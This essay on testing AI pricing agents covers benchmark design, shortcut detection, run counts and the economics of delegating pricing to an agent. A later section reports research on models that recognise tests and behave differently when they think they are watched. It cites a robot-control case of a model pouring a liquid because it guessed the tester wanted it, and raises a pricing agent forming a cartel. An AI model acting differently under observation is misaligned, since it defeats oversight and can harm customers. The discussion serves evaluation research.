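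3. State the demand formula in half of the runs and ask for a single price. Hide it in the other half and let the agent sell for 100 periods.
4. Repeat each of the 12 combinations 20 times, for 240 runs in all.
5. Report the average error with its sign, the spread of prices, the profit lost and the worst run for each combination.

When demand is hidden from the agent, its prices in the last 20 periods show what it learned, and its profit over all 100 periods includes what it lost while learning.

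Changing the cost exposes agents that use a shortcut. The table shows how much profit three shortcuts would lose.

| Marginal cost | Best price | Always charge 1.80 | Always charge 2.00 | Add 0.80 to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.66 | 3% | 20% | 21% |
| 1.13 | 1.84 | 0.6% | 6% | 2% |
| 1.72 | 2.12 | 64% | 8% | 42% |

An agent that set a price of 1.80 because it remembered that number from published papers would look almost perfect at the usual cost of 1, as would one that always added 0.80 to its cost. Both would do badly at a cost of 1.72.

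Suppose an agent's prices average 2.00 when the cost is 1.13 and demand is hidden, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Its average error is +0.16, which accounts for most of the roughly 8% of profit it loses. If it charges about 1.84 when given the demand formula, it can calculate the price and had probably misjudged demand. If it still charges 2.00, testing it in the second currency helps to explain why. An agent that makes the same proportional error would charge 7.40 there, while one that tends to choose round numbers might charge 7.00 or 7.50.

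Twenty runs are enough to detect a fairly small systematic error. If prices have a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, the average price has a standard error of 0.018, so an average error of 0.04 would usually be detectable, even though it reduces profit by less than half a percent. But twenty runs can easily miss rare, serious failures, since an agent that fails badly in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing all twenty without such a failure.

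A simple program is a demanding baseline. In the original market, the seller that tried four prices and then charged 1.80 would lose about 1.4% of its profit over 100 periods. An agent that lost 8% in the same market would be a poor replacement for that program.

To test whether the agent adapts, the researcher could lower the product's quality from 2 to 1.6 halfway through some of the runs with hidden demand. At a cost of 1.13, the best price would fall from 1.84 to about 1.62. An agent that kept charging 1.84 would earn 17% less profit than it would at the new best price.

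### Good at the exercise, bad at the job

An agent can make a decision well in a stylized test and still make the same kind of decision badly at work. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a game in which 60 colored balls appear one at a time. The agent can choose up to three of eight colors, and it earns a point for the ball it chooses and for every later ball of that color. Three colors are common and five are rare, but the agent doesn't know this. It does better if it lets the first ball of each color go and chooses a color only when it appears again.

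Wang and Xu then replaced the colors with eight types of math problem. In the most realistic version, the agent could write up to three scripts and reuse each one on later problems of the same type. In two intermediate versions, it only had to claim a type, either by choosing it or by submitting code that didn't have to work. The table shows how often the models used part of their budget on something the first time they saw it.

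| Model | Colored balls | Claiming a problem type | Claiming with code | Writing working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models usually waited in the ball game but rarely waited when they had to write working scripts, although the sequences were the same. Wang and Xu suspect that training on unrelated coding problems teaches models to focus on the current problem, since a tool saved during that training is never useful later.

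The mistake is less clear-cut than these percentages make it look. The agents knew only that there were eight types. Wang and Xu calculate that, across the sequences an agent with only that information might expect, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and choosing at first sight earns 36.7. In the sequences they used, waiting earns 43.0 points and choosing at first sight earns 34.6. An agent that expected almost no difference could easily change its strategy when the wording of the task changed. Both GPT models also ran without extended reasoning.

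Wang and Xu trained a Qwen model on the simple ball game, and the share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over to games with coins or arrows but not to math problems. Training a pricing agent on a stylized market could similarly raise its test score without making it better at running a shop.

A principal should test the agent with the same instructions, tools and sales records that it will use at work. Testing the underlying model alone is not enough, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same model priced very differently when they changed the information it received.

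### Scoring the weaker of two skills

An agent can also score well on a test by always making the same choice. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks in which every action has a price and the agent has a budget. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, and in-depth research costs 260. Some questions require the expensive research, while a cheap search is enough for others.

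Wu and colleagues divided the tasks into those that mainly tested spending more when necessary and those that mainly tested saving money. An agent's main score is its success rate in the group where it does worse. They checked the scoring with a fixed program that had access to the correct answers and always paid for expensive help. It succeeded in 76% of all tasks but in only 12% of those that tested saving, so its main score was 12%.

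Three language models that had to pay for each action scored 7% or less. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to its budget. On 115 questions that required in-depth research, Wu and colleagues raised the budget from 202 units to 370 and then 644. A successful approach cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought the research for none of the questions at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the highest. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the largest budget bought in-depth research for 19% of the questions that a cheap search could answer. Each result comes from a single run per task.

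Coding agents using newer models scored 45–54%, but they worked under different rules and didn't face the same prices. They completed both groups of tasks more often, but their scores don't show that they spent money more wisely.

The same scoring would help with discounts. Suppose the shop that buys a mug for $8 and sells it for $12 can offer 10% off. Of the test customers, 80% will buy only with the discount and 20% would pay full price. An agent that gives everyone the discount earns $2.80 per customer, or 92% of the maximum. Among the customers who would have paid full price, it earns only 70% of the maximum. Reporting the 70% as the main score would show that the agent gives discounts to customers who don't need them.

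Markets could likewise be split into those where the best price is rising and those where it is falling. An agent that always raised its prices would then fail in the second group.

### Exact scores or realistic shops

The more realistic a test is, the harder it is to calculate the best decision. Fish and colleagues chose stylized markets for EconEvals because they could calculate the best price in every period. This also let them tell when a model had almost mastered a level, which is impossible in Vending-Bench because the balance has no known upper limit.

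RetailBench is more realistic than EconEvals. Zhang and colleagues took its products, prices and sales patterns from real grocery records. Each store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. Only two of the seven models kept their store open for all 180 days.

The agents also had problems beyond pricing. Across all the models, they chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the highest-quality one 22% of the time, although poor quality led to more returns and worse reviews. They also handled at most eight products on an average day, while the fixed policy handled 38. Even this simulation leaves out competing stores and promotions.

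Long tests are also expensive to repeat. One run of Bazaar cost about $890 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $186 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten runs with Opus therefore cost almost $9,000, and a principal who could afford only one run would learn little about the model's reliability.

It makes sense to test an agent first with many cheap runs in a market model whose best price can be calculated exactly, then with a few runs in a realistic simulation, and finally with a limited trial in the real shop. The market model can rule out agents that can't calculate or learn a price. The simulation shows whether the remaining agents can still do so while managing stock and suppliers. Only the trial tests them with real customers, whose demand may not follow the researchers' formulas.

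### Tests that models outgrow, remember or recognize

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all get nearly full marks. In the EconEvals procurement task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 100 at the easiest level and 99.6 at the hardest, where it found the best solution in eight of 12 cases. Fish and colleagues can create harder versions by adding more products, which is much cheaper than writing new questions by hand. They note that payments to outside contributors for another benchmark, HLE, came to $500,000.

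A model may remember what it has read about a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the original Vending-Bench paper. Generating new costs and demand curves for every test would also make remembered answers useless, though a model could still remember a good strategy.

A model may detect that it is being tested, even when the test is new. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use, but this doesn't establish that the models acted on the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that such awareness could distort results in either direction. A model might behave better because it predicts that its actions will be judged, or worse because it treats them as having no consequences.

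Evidence from robot control suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when its reasoning didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. In one case, a model suspected a test, decided that the tester probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

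A pricing agent could form a cartel because it believes the customers are imaginary, or avoid one because it believes someone is watching. One way to check for this is to let the agent propose prices for a real shop while a person makes the final decision. The agent would see the same information as after taking over, and its proposals could not harm customers unless the person approved them.

### What score would justify delegation

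The score an agent needs varies between businesses, because they have different alternatives to the agent and its failures cost them different amounts. Suppose the best prices would earn a shop $100,000 a year before fixed costs. The owner's prices earn 92% of that, and the agent's would earn 95%. If the agent costs $1,000 a year to run, the owner gains $2,000 a year and some free time by using it. In a shop one tenth the size, the agent's prices would earn only $300 more than the owner's, which would not cover the $1,000 running cost.

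Safeguards can change whether the owner should delegate pricing, even if the agent's score stays the same. Suppose the agent in the larger shop also has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure, such as selling everything for a dollar. If that would cost $50,000, the average yearly loss is $2,500, more than the $2,000 the owner gains by delegating. If software requires a person's approval after a few sales at a new price, the failure might cost only $500. The average yearly loss would then be $25, far less than the gain from delegating.

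Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that work with less supervision. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They also suggest minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a limited trial to normal use. For pricing, Bichler and colleagues report that some vendors already offer an intermediate step, in which an agent prepares price changes and a person approves them.

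The person would have less to review if the agent could identify its own doubtful prices. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models estimate their overall chance of success better than older ones. But on one of the two benchmarks, they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An owner should therefore also check some of the prices the agent is confident about.

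Testing can't rule out rare failures, however good the agent's average result is. If an agent completes 20 independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14% per run. After 240 such runs, it could be as high as about 1.2%. An owner who could not survive one serious failure needs a spending or sales limit even if the agent passed every run.

A good score also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6 in Bazaar at default settings, so an automatic update could turn an acceptable agent into a poor one. The owner should repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or the information it receives.

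An agent can have a high profit score and still overcharge customers. The large retailer that overcharged all its customers by 1% would have scored 99.8%. A pricing service used by many shops should therefore also have separate limits on its average error for prices that are too high and too low. If its prices vary by 5% between runs, the average over 20 runs has a standard error of 1.1%, which is too large to detect a 1% overcharge reliably. Reducing the standard error to 0.5% would take about 100 runs.
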